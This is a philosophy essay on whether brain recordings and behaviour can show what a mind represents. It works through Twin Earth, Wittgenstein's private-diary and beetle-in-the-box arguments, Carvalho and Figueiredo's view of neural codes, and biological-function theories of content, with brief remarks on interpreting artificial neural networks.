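# Private mental states and public evidence: can brain measurements and behaviour show what a mind represents?

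## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

A person's thoughts and sensations seem to be available only to that person, although others can record their brain activity and watch their behaviour. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether this evidence can show what a mind represents, that is, what its thoughts and experiences are about. The disagreement belongs to the philosophy of mind, but it affects how neuroscientists describe their results and, more recently, how researchers describe what happens inside artificial neural networks.

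One ordinary case contains most of it. A woman lies in a brain scanner and looks at a screen. A photograph of a cat appears, the scanner records activity in her brain, and she says "cat". More than one observer can check each of the following:

- the photograph, and the moment at which it appeared
- the scanner's measurements
- her eye movements, and changes in her pulse that she may not notice herself
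- the word "cat", as a sound she made

These are public events. Carvalho and Figueiredo (2020), who use a cat picture in the same way in *Mental or Neural Representations*, count any observable object or event as public, including anything people say or do that expresses the state they are in.

The list leaves out how the cat looked to her, her thought that it resembles her neighbour's cat, and her wish to stroke it. These are private states, meaning sensations, perceptions, thoughts and desires as they are for the one who has them. "Private" here means only that hearing about such a state does not put other people in the position of the one who has it. The state need not be secret. She can tell everyone in the room that she wants to stroke the cat, and her telling them is a public event. Whether anything is private in a stronger sense is part of the dispute.

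### Representation, vehicle and content

A representation is something that stands for something else. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. The vehicle of a city map is the printed paper, and its content is that the streets are laid out in a certain way. In the scanner, the candidate vehicle is a pattern of firing in the woman's visual cortex, and the candidate content is that there is a cat. The two need separate names because someone can know a lot about a vehicle and nothing about its content. For example, the letters g-i-f-t mean "present" in English and "poison" in German, and a reader could not find out which was meant by examining the ink.

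On most accounts a representation can be wrong. A map that shows a bridge where the city has none is wrong. The city is the standard of correctness, meaning what makes a state or sign right or wrong. Martínez lists room for error among the widely agreed demands on any theory of representation, and gives the example of people who mistake a white wall for a red one. A representation can also be about something that does not exist. *Locating representations in the brain* (2024), the introduction to a collection of papers by philosophers and neuroscientists, gives the example of a child's thought about the Tooth Fairy, which has content but no object.

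A neural correlate is brain activity that regularly occurs together with a given stimulus, report or experience. If a pattern in the woman's visual cortex appears whenever a cat is on the screen, and rarely otherwise, it is a neural correlate of cat pictures. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, called decoding, by training a statistical model on many recordings and having it predict from a new recording what was on the screen. The target of decoding can also be a report or a mental state.

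Neuroscientists often call such correlates "representations". Carvalho and Figueiredo explain this usage as "a pattern of neural activity that reliably co-occurs" with a particular stimulus. Luis Favela, one of the speakers in Middlebrooks's *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025), found very different uses of the word across the literature and wondered whether neuroscientists know what they mean by it. The dispute is therefore partly about the word, but not entirely, because a correlation alone does not determine what the activity represents. *Locating representations in the brain* collects the reasons for this from several decades of philosophy.

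One reason is that a pattern can be wrong. Suppose the woman's "cat" pattern also appears when she sees a small fox in bad light. If the pattern's content is whatever it correlates with, then its content is "a cat, or a small fox in bad light", and the pattern was correct when she saw the fox. On that rule no pattern is ever wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Another reason is that some properties always occur together. Every animal with a heart has kidneys, so whatever correlates with one correlates with the other, but a person can think of an animal as having a heart without thinking of it as having kidneys.

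The photograph, the woman's seeing it and her saying "cat" all happen within a second or two, so the brain pattern the scanner records correlates with all three. An experimenter can separate the photograph from the word by asking her to stay silent. To separate the photograph from her seeing it, the experimenter needs to know when she saw it and when she did not, which requires some public sign, usually another report.

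### Attitudes to propositions, and states of persons and of brain parts

A propositional attitude is a state such as belief or desire, directed at something that can be true or false. The woman may believe that the cat is asleep, hope that it is, or suppose so for the sake of argument. These are different attitudes with the same content. If she believes that the cat is asleep and her sister believes that it is awake, they have the same attitude with different contents. Attitudes also differ in their standards of correctness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that beliefs are true or false, while desires are satisfied or unsatisfied. If the cat is awake, someone who believes it is asleep is mistaken, while someone who wants it to be asleep only has an unsatisfied desire.

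Evidence of what a system represents has to identify more than its active concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A decoder that outputs "cat" has identified a concept at most. The evidence also has to show the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that represents a war may be predicting it or aiming at it. Many beliefs are also inactive most of the time. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but a recording of her brain activity at that moment may contain no trace of that belief.

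Another distinction is between states of the whole person and states of parts of the brain. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, traces it to a 1969 book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Saying that a person recognises a famous painting is a personal-level description, while a neuroscientist who writes that the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, recognises faces is giving a subpersonal one. When the woman in the scanner sees a cat, her seeing it is a personal-level state, and the firing rate of particular neurons is a subpersonal one.

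Some philosophers object to the neuroscientist's way of talking. They argue that only a living creature sees or recognises anything, and that applying such verbs to part of the creature commits the "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what belongs to the whole. Dennett replied that parts of brains do things so much like guessing and deciding that stretching the words is justified. Whoever is right, evidence that a region of the woman's brain represents a cat doesn't count as evidence that her experience does without a further argument about how the two levels are related.

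### Three questions

"Can brain measurements and behaviour show what a mind represents?" sounds like one question. It is at least three, and people often run them together:

1. Are private states representations at all?
2. If they are, do all the public facts taken together fix their content?
3. Could an investigator identify that content from evidence?

Carvalho and Figueiredo deny that private states represent. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that a person who sees a cat simply sees it, and that neural activity represents only public events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* presents the opposing view. When someone looks at a piano, it looks to her to have a certain shape and colour. If it lacks them, her experience is illusory, but the piano still looked a certain way to her, and this is the content of her experience. PhilPeople's *Survey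 Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, list representationalism as only one of four theories of perceptual experience. The answer also need not be the same for every private state. A twinge of pain is less clearly about something than a belief that it is raining.

Facts fix a content if they leave only one content possible, whether or not anyone can find out which. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, uses the example of an imagined man called Karl. The physical facts fix Karl's beliefs and desires only if two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or desire. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. Lewis also describes an interpreter who knows every physical fact and works out the rest, but, as *Radical interpretation and decision theory* stresses, he does so only to dramatise the question of what depends on what.

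People who deny that the public facts fix content may mean either of two things. Some think there is no single content to fix. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out this view, beginning with W. V. Quine, on which there is never one uniquely correct way of determining what a person means and believes. Others think the person does have one definite thought, but that something other than the public facts must settle which thought it is, perhaps the character of the experience itself. An investigator could have trouble telling which view is correct, since on both of them several interpretations may fit all the evidence.

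To identify a state's content is to find out from evidence which content it has. An investigator fails at this when several incompatible hypotheses pass every test in use, a situation called non-identifiability. A better test may still distinguish between the hypotheses.

### Fixed, but not identified

A content can be fixed when nobody can identify it. The best-known illustration comes from Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), which imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and its English speakers call it "water", but it has a quite different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750, a man on Earth called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth, who matches him in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, both say "water".

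Putnam argues that Oscar and his double mean different things by "water". Oscar's word applies to H<sub>2</sub>O and his double's to XYZ, because those are the liquids that each man and his neighbours have been drinking and calling "water". In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart, and Putnam estimates that scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover that the two men understood the word differently. So the facts had already fixed what each man meant, although no investigator at the time could have identified it.

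Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers have extended his case to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes the extended version, in which Oscar believes that water quenches thirst, and his double, who has never come across any water, believes something else. (The two are physically identical only if we ignore that the human body is about 60 per cent water.) If that is right, brain and behaviour alone do not fix the content of a belief, since the two men's brains and behaviour are the same. Brain, behaviour and surroundings together might fix it, so it matters a good deal whether "all the public facts" include a person's surroundings.

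Some philosophers reject the verdict. The same entry cites a 2009 poll of philosophers in which 51.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism, the view that some mental content depends on the thinker's surroundings, and 20 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, which denies it. One internalist reply is that XYZ might be another kind of water. Another is that Oscar and his double share a second, "narrow" content that does not depend on where they live.

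The distinction between fixing and identifying does not depend on Twin Earth. A sailor who drowned two thousand years ago might have been thinking of one of his two sisters as he died. Facts about his brain and his life may well have fixed which sister it was, but every trace of those facts has gone, so nobody will ever know. Oscar's investigator, by contrast, had the evidence in the lakes around him but lacked the chemistry to use it.

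The reverse combination is much harder to defend. If the public facts are compatible with two contents, an investigator who has only those facts cannot decide between them without adding something, usually an assumption. For example, the investigator might assume that other people's experiences are related to their brain activity in the same way as the investigator's own. That assumption may be entirely reasonable, but it is not one of the measurements.

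Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, and nobody comes close to having the facts it would require for a human being. Chalmers observes that artificial neural networks are different. Researchers can read out every weight, the numbers that training leaves in the network, and every activation, the list of numbers that makes up the network's state at one point in its computation. They can also change one of these numbers and run the network again. If two researchers share that complete record and still disagree about what the network represents, they must differ about something outside the network, such as how its training connects it to the world, or about what it takes for a state to have content, because neither is missing any measurements of the network itself.

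## Wittgenstein's private diary and the beetle in the box

Carvalho and Figueiredo, like many philosophers who deny that private states represent, start from a few pages of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (*Philosophische Untersuchungen*, 1953). The book is a series of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined opponent. These pages discuss words for sensations, not brain recordings, but they matter here because a representation must be able to be wrong, and Wittgenstein argues that a sign only one person could ever understand cannot be wrong.

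In section 243, Wittgenstein describes a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that nobody else can understand it. This language is private in a stronger sense than the scanned woman's wish to stroke the cat, which she can tell anyone about. A secret code does not qualify, because other people can work it out. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, gives the example of Samuel Pepys, who wrote parts of his diary in a code that later readers deciphered. The ordinary word "pain" does not qualify either. Wittgenstein suggests that a child who has hurt himself cries, and that adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to replace the crying, so other people are involved from the start. For a language to be private in the strong sense, we have to imagine sensations that have no natural expression.

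### The diary

In section 258 Wittgenstein imagines someone who tries to start such a language:

1. A diarist has a certain sensation and wants to record when it comes back. She will write "S" in a calendar on every day she has it.
2. She cannot define "S" in words, because other people could then understand it.
3. She therefore tries to define it by example, as one might define "puce" by pointing at a piece of coloured card. Nobody can point a finger at a sensation, so she concentrates her attention on it while she writes the sign.
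4. A definition has to settle what the sign means from then on. If her act of attention did this, it must enable her to remember the connection between "S" and the sensation correctly.
5. Nothing distinguishes remembering it correctly from seeming to. As Wittgenstein puts it, "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and he concludes that one cannot speak of "correct" here at all.

The last step is the difficult one. Law points out that someone who has defined "puce" by the colour of a card can keep the card in a drawer. If a curtain seems puce to her but doesn't match the card, she was wrong about the curtain. The card gives her a standard of correctness, which the diarist lacks.

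Suppose she had the sensation on Monday, has a feeling again on Thursday, and writes "S". It looks as though the entry must be right if Thursday's feeling is the same as Monday's and wrong if it is different. But the same in what respect? Monday's feeling may have been warm, faint and on her left side, while Thursday's is warm and faint but on her right. On Monday she attended to the whole of it and did not select any one feature. (Even this description gives her too much, since "warm" and "left" are words that other people understand. Wittgenstein notes that the same is true of "sensation", and even of "something".)

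### What the argument needs as a premise

Philosophers disagree about why the missing standard should deprive "S" of meaning, and each explanation needs a premise of its own.

Some read Wittgenstein as demanding verification. Hans-Johann Glock, whom Law quotes, holds that a standard of correctness must be one that somebody could use, at least in principle, to tell correct applications from incorrect ones. Law rejects this, using the example of a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks, the prisoner wonders whether the sign marks days with a rat or days without one. He has no written key and nobody to ask, but surely he has been following a rule all along.

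The prisoner example shows that someone can follow a rule without being able to check that he is following it. It does not quite refute Glock, because other people can observe rats, and a guard with a hidden camera could have compared them with the diary. Law would need a prisoner who recorded something no guard could observe, but that case would be the same as Wittgenstein's original diary.

Critics have also charged Wittgenstein with verificationism, the doctrine that a statement nobody could verify has no meaning. A crude version would make it meaningless to ask which of his two sisters the drowned sailor was thinking of. In his lectures of 1946–47, Wittgenstein discussed a very similar case, the biographer Lytton Strachey's description of what Queen Victoria thought as she lay dying. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, quotes the philosopher Peter Geach's report that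 Wittgenstein expressly rejected the view that this description was meaningless because unverifiable. It had meaning through its connection with the general practice of describing people's thoughts, much as a chess move sketched on a scrap of paper has meaning through the practice of playing chess.

Other students' notes are less clear. In one set, Wittgenstein asks what sense the description could have if Strachey could not conceivably know. But if Geach is right, Wittgenstein required a statement to belong to a public practice and did not require a way to check every statement. "S" belongs to no public practice.

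This fits better with readings that take the diary to be about definitions. Law reports that Marie McGinn treats it as a comment on the preceding section, where Wittgenstein says that a good deal must already be in place in a language before naming a thing achieves anything. If someone points at a pencil and says "tove", the word might mean pencils, that one pencil, yellow, or wooden things. A listener who already knows that "tove" is a colour word can rule out most of these, but pointing alone does not rule them out. The premise is that a definition by example works only if something besides the example settles what kind of thing the word applies to, and that a solitary act of attention cannot settle it.

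Law replies that public language cannot have begun with a bare act of pointing either. It must have begun in some other way, and he sees no reason why a private language could not begin that way too. This is a fair challenge, but the most likely other way is unavailable to the diarist. Wittgenstein stresses that communication depends on people agreeing in their judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* adds that most children can learn to look where an adult points, while cats react almost at random. Adults also correct children, in surroundings that both can see. By hypothesis, the diarist has nobody who could correct her use of "S".

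The diarist's best defence may be that she is built to group certain feelings together, as infants group colours before they can talk. *Triangulation and the Private Language Argument* raises a related objection to McGinn, that leaving the type of feeling unspecified can be harmless. Such a tendency might settle what counts as "the same" without any public practice, but it is not clear that a tendency can supply a standard. Whatever Thursday's feeling was like, she tended to write "S" when she had it. Calling the entry a mistake requires saying that the tendency misfired, and so far nothing distinguishes a misfire from a more complicated tendency.

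Saul Kripke generalised this difficulty in a 1982 book. All the sums a person has done fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that agrees with addition on those sums and gives 5 for every other. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, answers that she counts as meaning addition if her community accepts her answers. That premise would immediately rule out a private language, but it is a very strong assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it would make the diary passage superfluous.

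Other philosophers think it a mistake to look for a premise at all. Barry Stroud finds no theory of meaning or mind in these remarks and believes that Wittgenstein intended none. Cora Diamond holds that a phrase is nonsense only because nobody has given it a meaning, never because of what its words mean. Wittgenstein's example of five o'clock on the sun, which Munz discusses, illustrates this. Every word is familiar, and it takes a moment to notice that nobody has said what would count as its being five o'clock there. "A language that only I can understand" would be a phrase of the same sort, and the diary would be a failed attempt to give it a meaning.

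This reading relies only on a competent speaker's ability to tell sense from nonsense. Its weakness is that even several failed attempts do not show that the next will fail. It therefore challenges anyone who still finds the idea of a private language intelligible, but does not prove them wrong. Stephen Mulhall prefers this reading but accepts that the text can also support the more traditional ones.

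### Can memory check memory?

The diarist might naturally reply that she remembers Monday's sensation and can compare Thursday's with it. Wittgenstein answers in section 265 with the example of a traveller who is unsure when her train leaves and recalls how the timetable page looked. This helps only if her memory of the page could itself be found accurate or inaccurate. Otherwise, he writes, it is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

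A. J. Ayer disagreed. In a 1954 symposium with Rush Rhees, a former student of Wittgenstein's, he argued that every check ends in something that nobody checks. The traveller can look at the printed timetable at the station, but she still has to trust her eyes and recognise the figures. Ayer thought that if unchecked recognition is good enough for reading the timetable, it should be good enough for identifying a sensation.

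Ayer's reply seems to me decisive against an argument from the unreliability of memory, or at least nobody has found a version of that argument that doesn't also undermine public language.

Anthony Kenny pointed out, however, that the diary passage is about remembering what "S" means, not about recognising every new case without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and places the problem on the first day, before memory is involved. The railway printed a definite time on the page, so a memory of the page can be accurate or inaccurate. If the diarist's act of attention did not give "S" a meaning, she has no definite meaning to remember, correctly or incorrectly. Ayer's reply therefore does not answer the argument about definitions, and the case against the diary has to rest on that argument.

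Peter Hacker, whom Law also discusses, adds that a remembered sample could not explain how the diarist knows what "S" means. To pick the right sample from all her past feelings, she must already know which of them was S. She can identify the card in the drawer by reading its label, but a remembered feeling has no label. Hacker's argument rules out the sample as an explanation, but people recognise many things without consulting a sample, and Wittgenstein himself says that nobody identifies her own pain by means of criteria. He thinks the diarist is not entitled to say the same about S, because she has given up the crying, the wincing and the shared use of "pain" that in ordinary life leave no room for the question "Is this really pain?"

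Ayer also used the example of a Robinson Crusoe who is shipwrecked before he has learned any language and invents words for the things around him, as Asaro (1994) retells in *A Case for Private Language*. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* argues that Crusoe, like the diarist, has only his memory and his senses, so an argument that rules out her signs seems to rule out his too, although most philosophers think that his language is possible.

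But Crusoe can discover that he was wrong. He may call a distant bird by his word for gulls, then see when it lands near him that it is something else. A sailor who came ashore could also learn the word from him. The diarist cannot examine last Thursday's feeling again to check whether he named it correctly.

### The manometer

In section 270 Wittgenstein gives "S" a use. The diarist finds that whenever she has the sensation, a manometer (a pressure gauge) shows that her blood pressure is rising. She can then report a rise without using the manometer, and the manometer can show that a report was wrong.

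Wittgenstein denies that the manometer supplies the missing standard or shows that the diarist was naming the same sensation all along. Even if she regularly misidentified the sensation, it would make no difference as long as her entries went with rising blood pressure. He compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks as if it adjusts a machine but is not connected to anything. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, the manometer does give "S" a meaning, but a public one. "S" could mean "the sensation of my blood pressure rising", or even just "blood pressure rising".

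If one day she writes "S" and the needle does not move, either she mistook some other feeling for S, or she had S without a rise in blood pressure. She cannot tell which from the manometer. She can use it to check what she says about her blood pressure, but she can use it to check what she says about the sensation only if she assumes that S and a rise in blood pressure always occur together. Her only grounds for that assumption are her earlier entries, which are what she wanted to check.

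*Last Rites for the Private Language Argument (2017)* objects that Wittgenstein's supposition requires a miracle. If the diarist is hopeless at identifying her sensations but her entries still match her blood pressure, the relation between sensation and blood pressure must keep changing in a way that hides her errors. That would violate the principle that like causes have like effects.

The objection works against errors that vary from day to day. It would be a strange coincidence if an itch on Tuesday and an ache on Friday both went with rising blood pressure and both led her to write "S", so a single recurring feeling is the better hypothesis. An investigator who accepts this hypothesis relies on the principle about causes as well as on the manometer.

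A steady error, however, would not require a miracle. Perhaps every feeling since the first day has been of a second kind, which she mistakes for the first. Causes and effects would then be regular, and no manometer reading would reveal the error. This looks like a case of non-identifiability, but Wittgenstein holds that steady error and no error are the same hypothesis described in two ways. He needs the premise that a difference that never affects how anyone uses "S" cannot be a difference in what "S" means. This is plausible for the meaning of the sign, but much less plausible for the feelings themselves, since two feelings might differ even if no word marked the difference.

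The measurement thus supplies a standard for using the word, so the word's meaning does not depend on a private object. The sensation may still be useful, since it lets the diarist report a rise in blood pressure without looking at the manometer. The same distinction between what gives a word its meaning and what enables someone to apply it matters when researchers check a language model's reports about itself against its activations.

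### The beetle

The word "pain" has always had a public use, unlike "S", which had none until it was linked to the manometer. In section 293 Wittgenstein uses a story to answer the tempting idea that each person knows what "pain" means only from her own case. Everyone has a box with something in it, which they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. Each person might have something different in their box, the things might keep changing, and a box might even be empty.

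Suppose "beetle" nevertheless has an established use among these people. For example, anyone who says "My beetle is restless" might be allowed to leave work early. A newcomer could learn when to say this and what happens afterwards without knowing what is in anyone else's box. So the word is not the name of the thing in the box. Wittgenstein says one can "divide through" by the thing, as one cancels a common factor in a fraction.

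Wittgenstein meant the diary to show that inward attention cannot give a sign its meaning. He uses the beetle to add that when a sign already has a meaning, a private object contributes nothing to it. He concludes only that if words for sensations work like names for objects, the object is irrelevant. He therefore rejects the comparison with names, but does not deny that people have sensations. When his opponent accuses him of turning the sensation into nothing, he answers that it is "not a Something, but not a Nothing either". He also asks what difference could be greater than the one between pain behaviour with pain and without it.

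The beetle story may assume what Wittgenstein is supposed to reject. In the story, there is a fact about what each box contains, if anything, even though only its owner knows what it is. If minds are like the boxes, there is also a fact about whether red looks the same to two people, even though the word "red" doesn't express it.

Wittgenstein's defenders can reply that the boxes belong to his opponent's picture, which he adopts to see where it leads. In section 294 he challenges that picture, suggesting that someone who admits to having no idea what kind of thing another person has before him has no good reason to say that person has anything there. This reply clears Wittgenstein of contradicting himself, but an opponent can still accept that "pain" has a public meaning and believe that there is a further fact about how pain feels to each person. The beetle example alone does not rule out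 that further fact.

Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed a way to talk about what is in other people's boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he would analyse "Bismarck's sensation is excruciating" as "Something is a sensation, Bismarck has it now, and it is excruciating". Other people can understand this without having felt the sensation. "Beetle" could likewise mean "whatever is in the box". Wittgenstein can answer that "sensation" is already a public word, so Russell has not explained how a private object gives a word its meaning. That is true, but a description in public words may still pick out something private.

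The boxes also differ from minds in that nothing in the story requires the beetles to have any effects, whereas pain makes people cry out and pull their hands away. In section 296, Wittgenstein's opponent insists that something accompanies his cry of pain and that he cries out because of it. If he is right, a person who lacked the sensation would sooner or later behave differently. So even if the sensation plays no part in the meaning of "pain", it could still have causes and effects that other people can measure.

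### From sensations to beliefs and desires

The diarist's problem was that nothing could make an entry wrong. Beliefs and desires don't seem to have this problem. If the woman in the scanner believes the cat is asleep, her belief is correct only if the cat is asleep, however things seem to her. So even if a purely private sign has no standard of correctness, beliefs and desires may still have one.

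Something still has to make her belief a belief about the cat. Jerry Fodor held that people think in an inner language whose terms can refer to public objects. Kenny had argued that Wittgenstein's argument applies to the inner vehicles of thought whether or not they form a language. Fodor argued both that Wittgenstein's argument did not apply to his view and that it was a bad argument anyway. Whether it applies depends largely on where the inner terms get their content. If a thinker gives a term its content by attending to a private image and resolving to use the term for it, she is in the diarist's position. If the content comes from what causes the term to occur, or from its role in guiding what she does, she performs no private act of naming. Other people can then in principle investigate the facts that fix the content, so the diary argument gives no reason to reject this kind of account.

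Figueiredo (2019), in *The Problem of the Unbridgeable Ontological Gap*, extends Wittgenstein's approach to intentions. On this view, when someone says "I have the intention of grabbing a coffee", the words "grabbing a coffee" express the intention rather than report the content of an inner state. Other people say that the speaker has the intention if, for example, she then tries to get a coffee. Wittgenstein makes a related point in section 247, where he remarks that "Only you can know if you had that intention" explains how people use the word "intention" and leaves no room for the speaker to be uncertain.

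This may be a correct account of how people talk about intentions, but an intention can still succeed or fail, since she either gets the coffee or does not. On many accounts that is enough for it to have content. Figueiredo objects to content in experience on the grounds that a person with access to it should be able to check whether her experiences are what she thinks they are. This counts against theories on which people inspect the contents of their own minds, but not against the view that a state has content because of its connections with the world, which its owner may know no better than anyone else. Carvalho and Figueiredo apply the diary and the beetle to seeing a cat, which is a harder case than either the sensation S or the belief that the cat is asleep because it has something in common with both.

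## A person sees a cat in a scanner: does the brain activity represent anything, and for whom?

A woman in a scanner looks at a picture of a cat while a researcher next door records a pattern in her visual cortex that regularly occurs with such pictures. According to Carvalho and Figueiredo, the pattern represents the picture for the researcher but represents nothing for the woman. They are therefore happy for neuroscientists to keep talking about neural representations.

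### The argument in six steps

Carvalho and Figueiredo treat representing as a relation between four things, which are easier to follow with a letter for each:

- R, the thing that does the representing
- T, the thing that R represents
- M, the means by which R represents T
- U, the user who takes R to stand for T

So R stands for T by means M for user U. (In their own formula A stands for B, yet they call A "the represented element", which makes it easy to read backwards.) They compare neural codes, meaning patterns that researchers extract from recordings, with three familiar examples:

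| R | M | T |
|---|---|---|
| a city map | rules of mapping, such as the scale | the city |
| smoke | cause and effect | the fire |
| the word "book" | training in how people use the word | a book |
| a neural code | correlation | a stimulus or other public event |

Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Nothing represents by itself. R represents T only by some means and for some user.
2. Raw recordings of brain activity are meaningless. Researchers obtain a neural code from them by statistical analysis, which relies on knowing when each stimulus appeared.
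3. A neural code therefore represents public events, by correlation, for the researcher.
4. Nothing can serve as R or as T without a standard of correctness, and private states have none.
5. The woman's seeing the cat therefore represents nothing, and nothing represents it.
6. For her, the same brain activity is part of what seeing the cat consists in. It constitutes her seeing and does not represent anything.

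### Smoke and maps

Step 2 is a fair description of laboratory work. A researcher who lost the record of which picture appeared when would have hours of fluctuating signals and no way to pick out the cat pattern. But the analysis only reveals a correlation that already existed. The woman's brain activity correlated with cats before anyone scanned her, just as the number of rings in a tree trunk matched the tree's age before anyone counted them.

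Smoke is the closest of the three familiar examples to a neural code, because its connection with fire does not depend on anyone's rules or training. *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality* (Morgan and Piccinini, 2017) calls this connection "natural meaning", a term from the philosopher Paul Grice, and points out that it is found everywhere in nature and cannot be correct or incorrect. A map can itself be wrong, but if a theatre's smoke machine leads someone to shout "Fire!", only the person is mistaken.

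Carvalho and Figueiredo accept this consequence. They say that something can represent without having content, reference or a truth value, if a reader knows how to use it. Step 3 then means that an informed researcher can infer the cat picture from the brain pattern. Hardly anyone would deny that, but it leaves open whether brain activity also represents as a map does, in a way that can be wrong.

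It also leaves out other parts of the woman's brain, which respond to activity in her visual cortex without a list of the pictures and may use the information in it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reports a worry among neuroscientists that their colleagues study what an experimenter can read from brain activity when they should study what the rest of the brain can read from it. In one experiment Heemskerk cites, only some of the information researchers could decode was statistically related to participants' later behaviour. There is a fact about which information the brain uses, and it doesn't depend on what researchers can decode.

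Carvalho and Figueiredo would answer that a region of cortex is not a user, since they require a user to be a subject with cognitive capacities. Maps do need such a user, but opponents of this view dispute that every representation does. Carvalho and Figueiredo therefore need an argument for the general claim, and a list of examples in which people interpret the representations does not supply one.

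### A memory that is wrong

For step 4, Carvalho and Figueiredo rely on Wittgenstein's diary and beetle examples. They conclude that there are no criteria for identifying an inner state or for verifying what anyone says about it. For example, someone who remembers an event but has no public record of it cannot check her memory, so she will go on remembering the event as she does now.

The example seems to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose she remembers leaving her keys on the kitchen table when she left them in the car. Her memory is wrong even if she can't discover the mistake because there was no camera in the kitchen.

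A memory of the keys, like a belief about the cat, is correct or incorrect depending on the world, not on a private sample, so the diary argument does not apply to it. Philosophers disagree about whether seeing can be correct or incorrect in the same way, and the diary argument does not settle that question.

Carvalho and Figueiredo are also unclear about the other half of step 5, that nothing represents private states. They write in their conclusion that patterns of neural activity represent "expressed private states", but they say in a diagram caption that a private state cannot be determined in any way, because there is nothing to compare it with. They probably mean that the pattern represents the expression, such as the woman's saying "cat", and not the seeing that she expresses. That reading is consistent, but it makes step 6 hard to support.

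### The interpreter's own thoughts

Suppose that every representation needs a user. The researcher has come to believe that a certain pattern of brain activity occurs when a person sees a cat. Her belief is about patterns and cats, and it could be false, for example if a programming error swapped the labels for cats and dogs. If her belief is a representation, it also needs a user, who must have beliefs that need a user, and so on without end.

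Carvalho and Figueiredo can stop the regress by applying step 5 to the researcher and saying that her thoughts, as private states, don't represent anything and so need no reader. But they also say that the "aboutness" of a neural code depends on an observer who has learned to read it. They therefore trace the code's aboutness to the observer's thoughts without explaining how those thoughts come to be about cats.

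Morgan and Piccinini object similarly to interpretivism, the view that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires the most charitable and predictive interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. They argue that if the states neuroscientists describe have content only because someone interprets them, describing those states cannot explain how anyone comes to think about anything.

A follower of Wittgenstein could give a better answer, that the researcher's understanding may consist in what she can do in public: label new recordings, explain her labels, and correct them when a colleague finds the programming error. This avoids the regress and explains how she can be wrong. But the woman in the scanner has similar abilities. She can point to the cat, call it a cat, and correct herself if it turns out to be a small fox. If such abilities are enough for the researcher's thoughts to be about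 cats, they should be enough for the woman's thoughts too.

### Does the activity constitute her seeing?

Step 6 needs evidence that this brain activity, rather than some other, constitutes seeing the cat. The most useful experiments keep the stimulus the same while the experience changes. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a face to the other. Most people see the house for a few seconds, then the face, then the house again, rather than a mixture. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) cites recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people in which activity changed with what the subject saw, even in early visual areas.

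They also cite evidence that such activity is not enough for seeing. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, the alternation continues under anaesthesia. People with damage to this area can have "blindsight", in which they succeed at simple visual tasks without consciously experiencing what they are responding to. So some brain activity carries information about a stimulus that the person does not consciously see.

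To find out which brain activity constitutes seeing, researchers have to compare occasions when someone sees the house with occasions when she does not, usually relying on her reports to tell them apart. The reports are public, so Carvalho and Figueiredo can accept them as data. The difficulty is the inference from "she reports a house" to "she sees a house". If they allow it, private states can be correlated with brain activity after all, and it is no longer clear why a neural pattern could not represent a private state in the same way as it represents a picture. If they reject it, the experiments show only which activity goes with which reports.

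The general view that minds depend on brains would not give them a reason to single out the visual cortex, and they also describe mental states as arising from the brain, body and environment together.

Even if step 6 is true, it doesn't show that the activity represents nothing for the woman. Printed paper constitutes a map, and the map represents a city. Brain activity might likewise constitute her seeing the cat and be the vehicle of a representation of the cat. Carvalho and Figueiredo are right that she doesn't look at an inner picture and then infer that there is a cat in front of her, but many theories of representation don't involve anyone looking at an inner picture.

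### What the frog's signal means

The best-known theories of this kind start from biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a diseased heart that cannot pump fails to perform that function whether or not a doctor ever examines it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories hold that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and their supporters usually explain a thing's function as what it was selected for doing, by natural selection or a similar process. Philosophers who have developed the idea include Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea.

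Thomson and Piccinini give a definition for sensory signals. A state S represents that P if the system that produces S has the function of producing it in such a way that two things hold:

- S carries information that P, which means that S makes P more probable
- S can guide the animal's behaviour with respect to P

For motor commands, the function is to produce S so that S brings about P. A command to pick up an orange succeeds if the hand picks up the orange. Nobody needs to read either kind of signal. Both kinds can go wrong, because a system can fail to perform its function.

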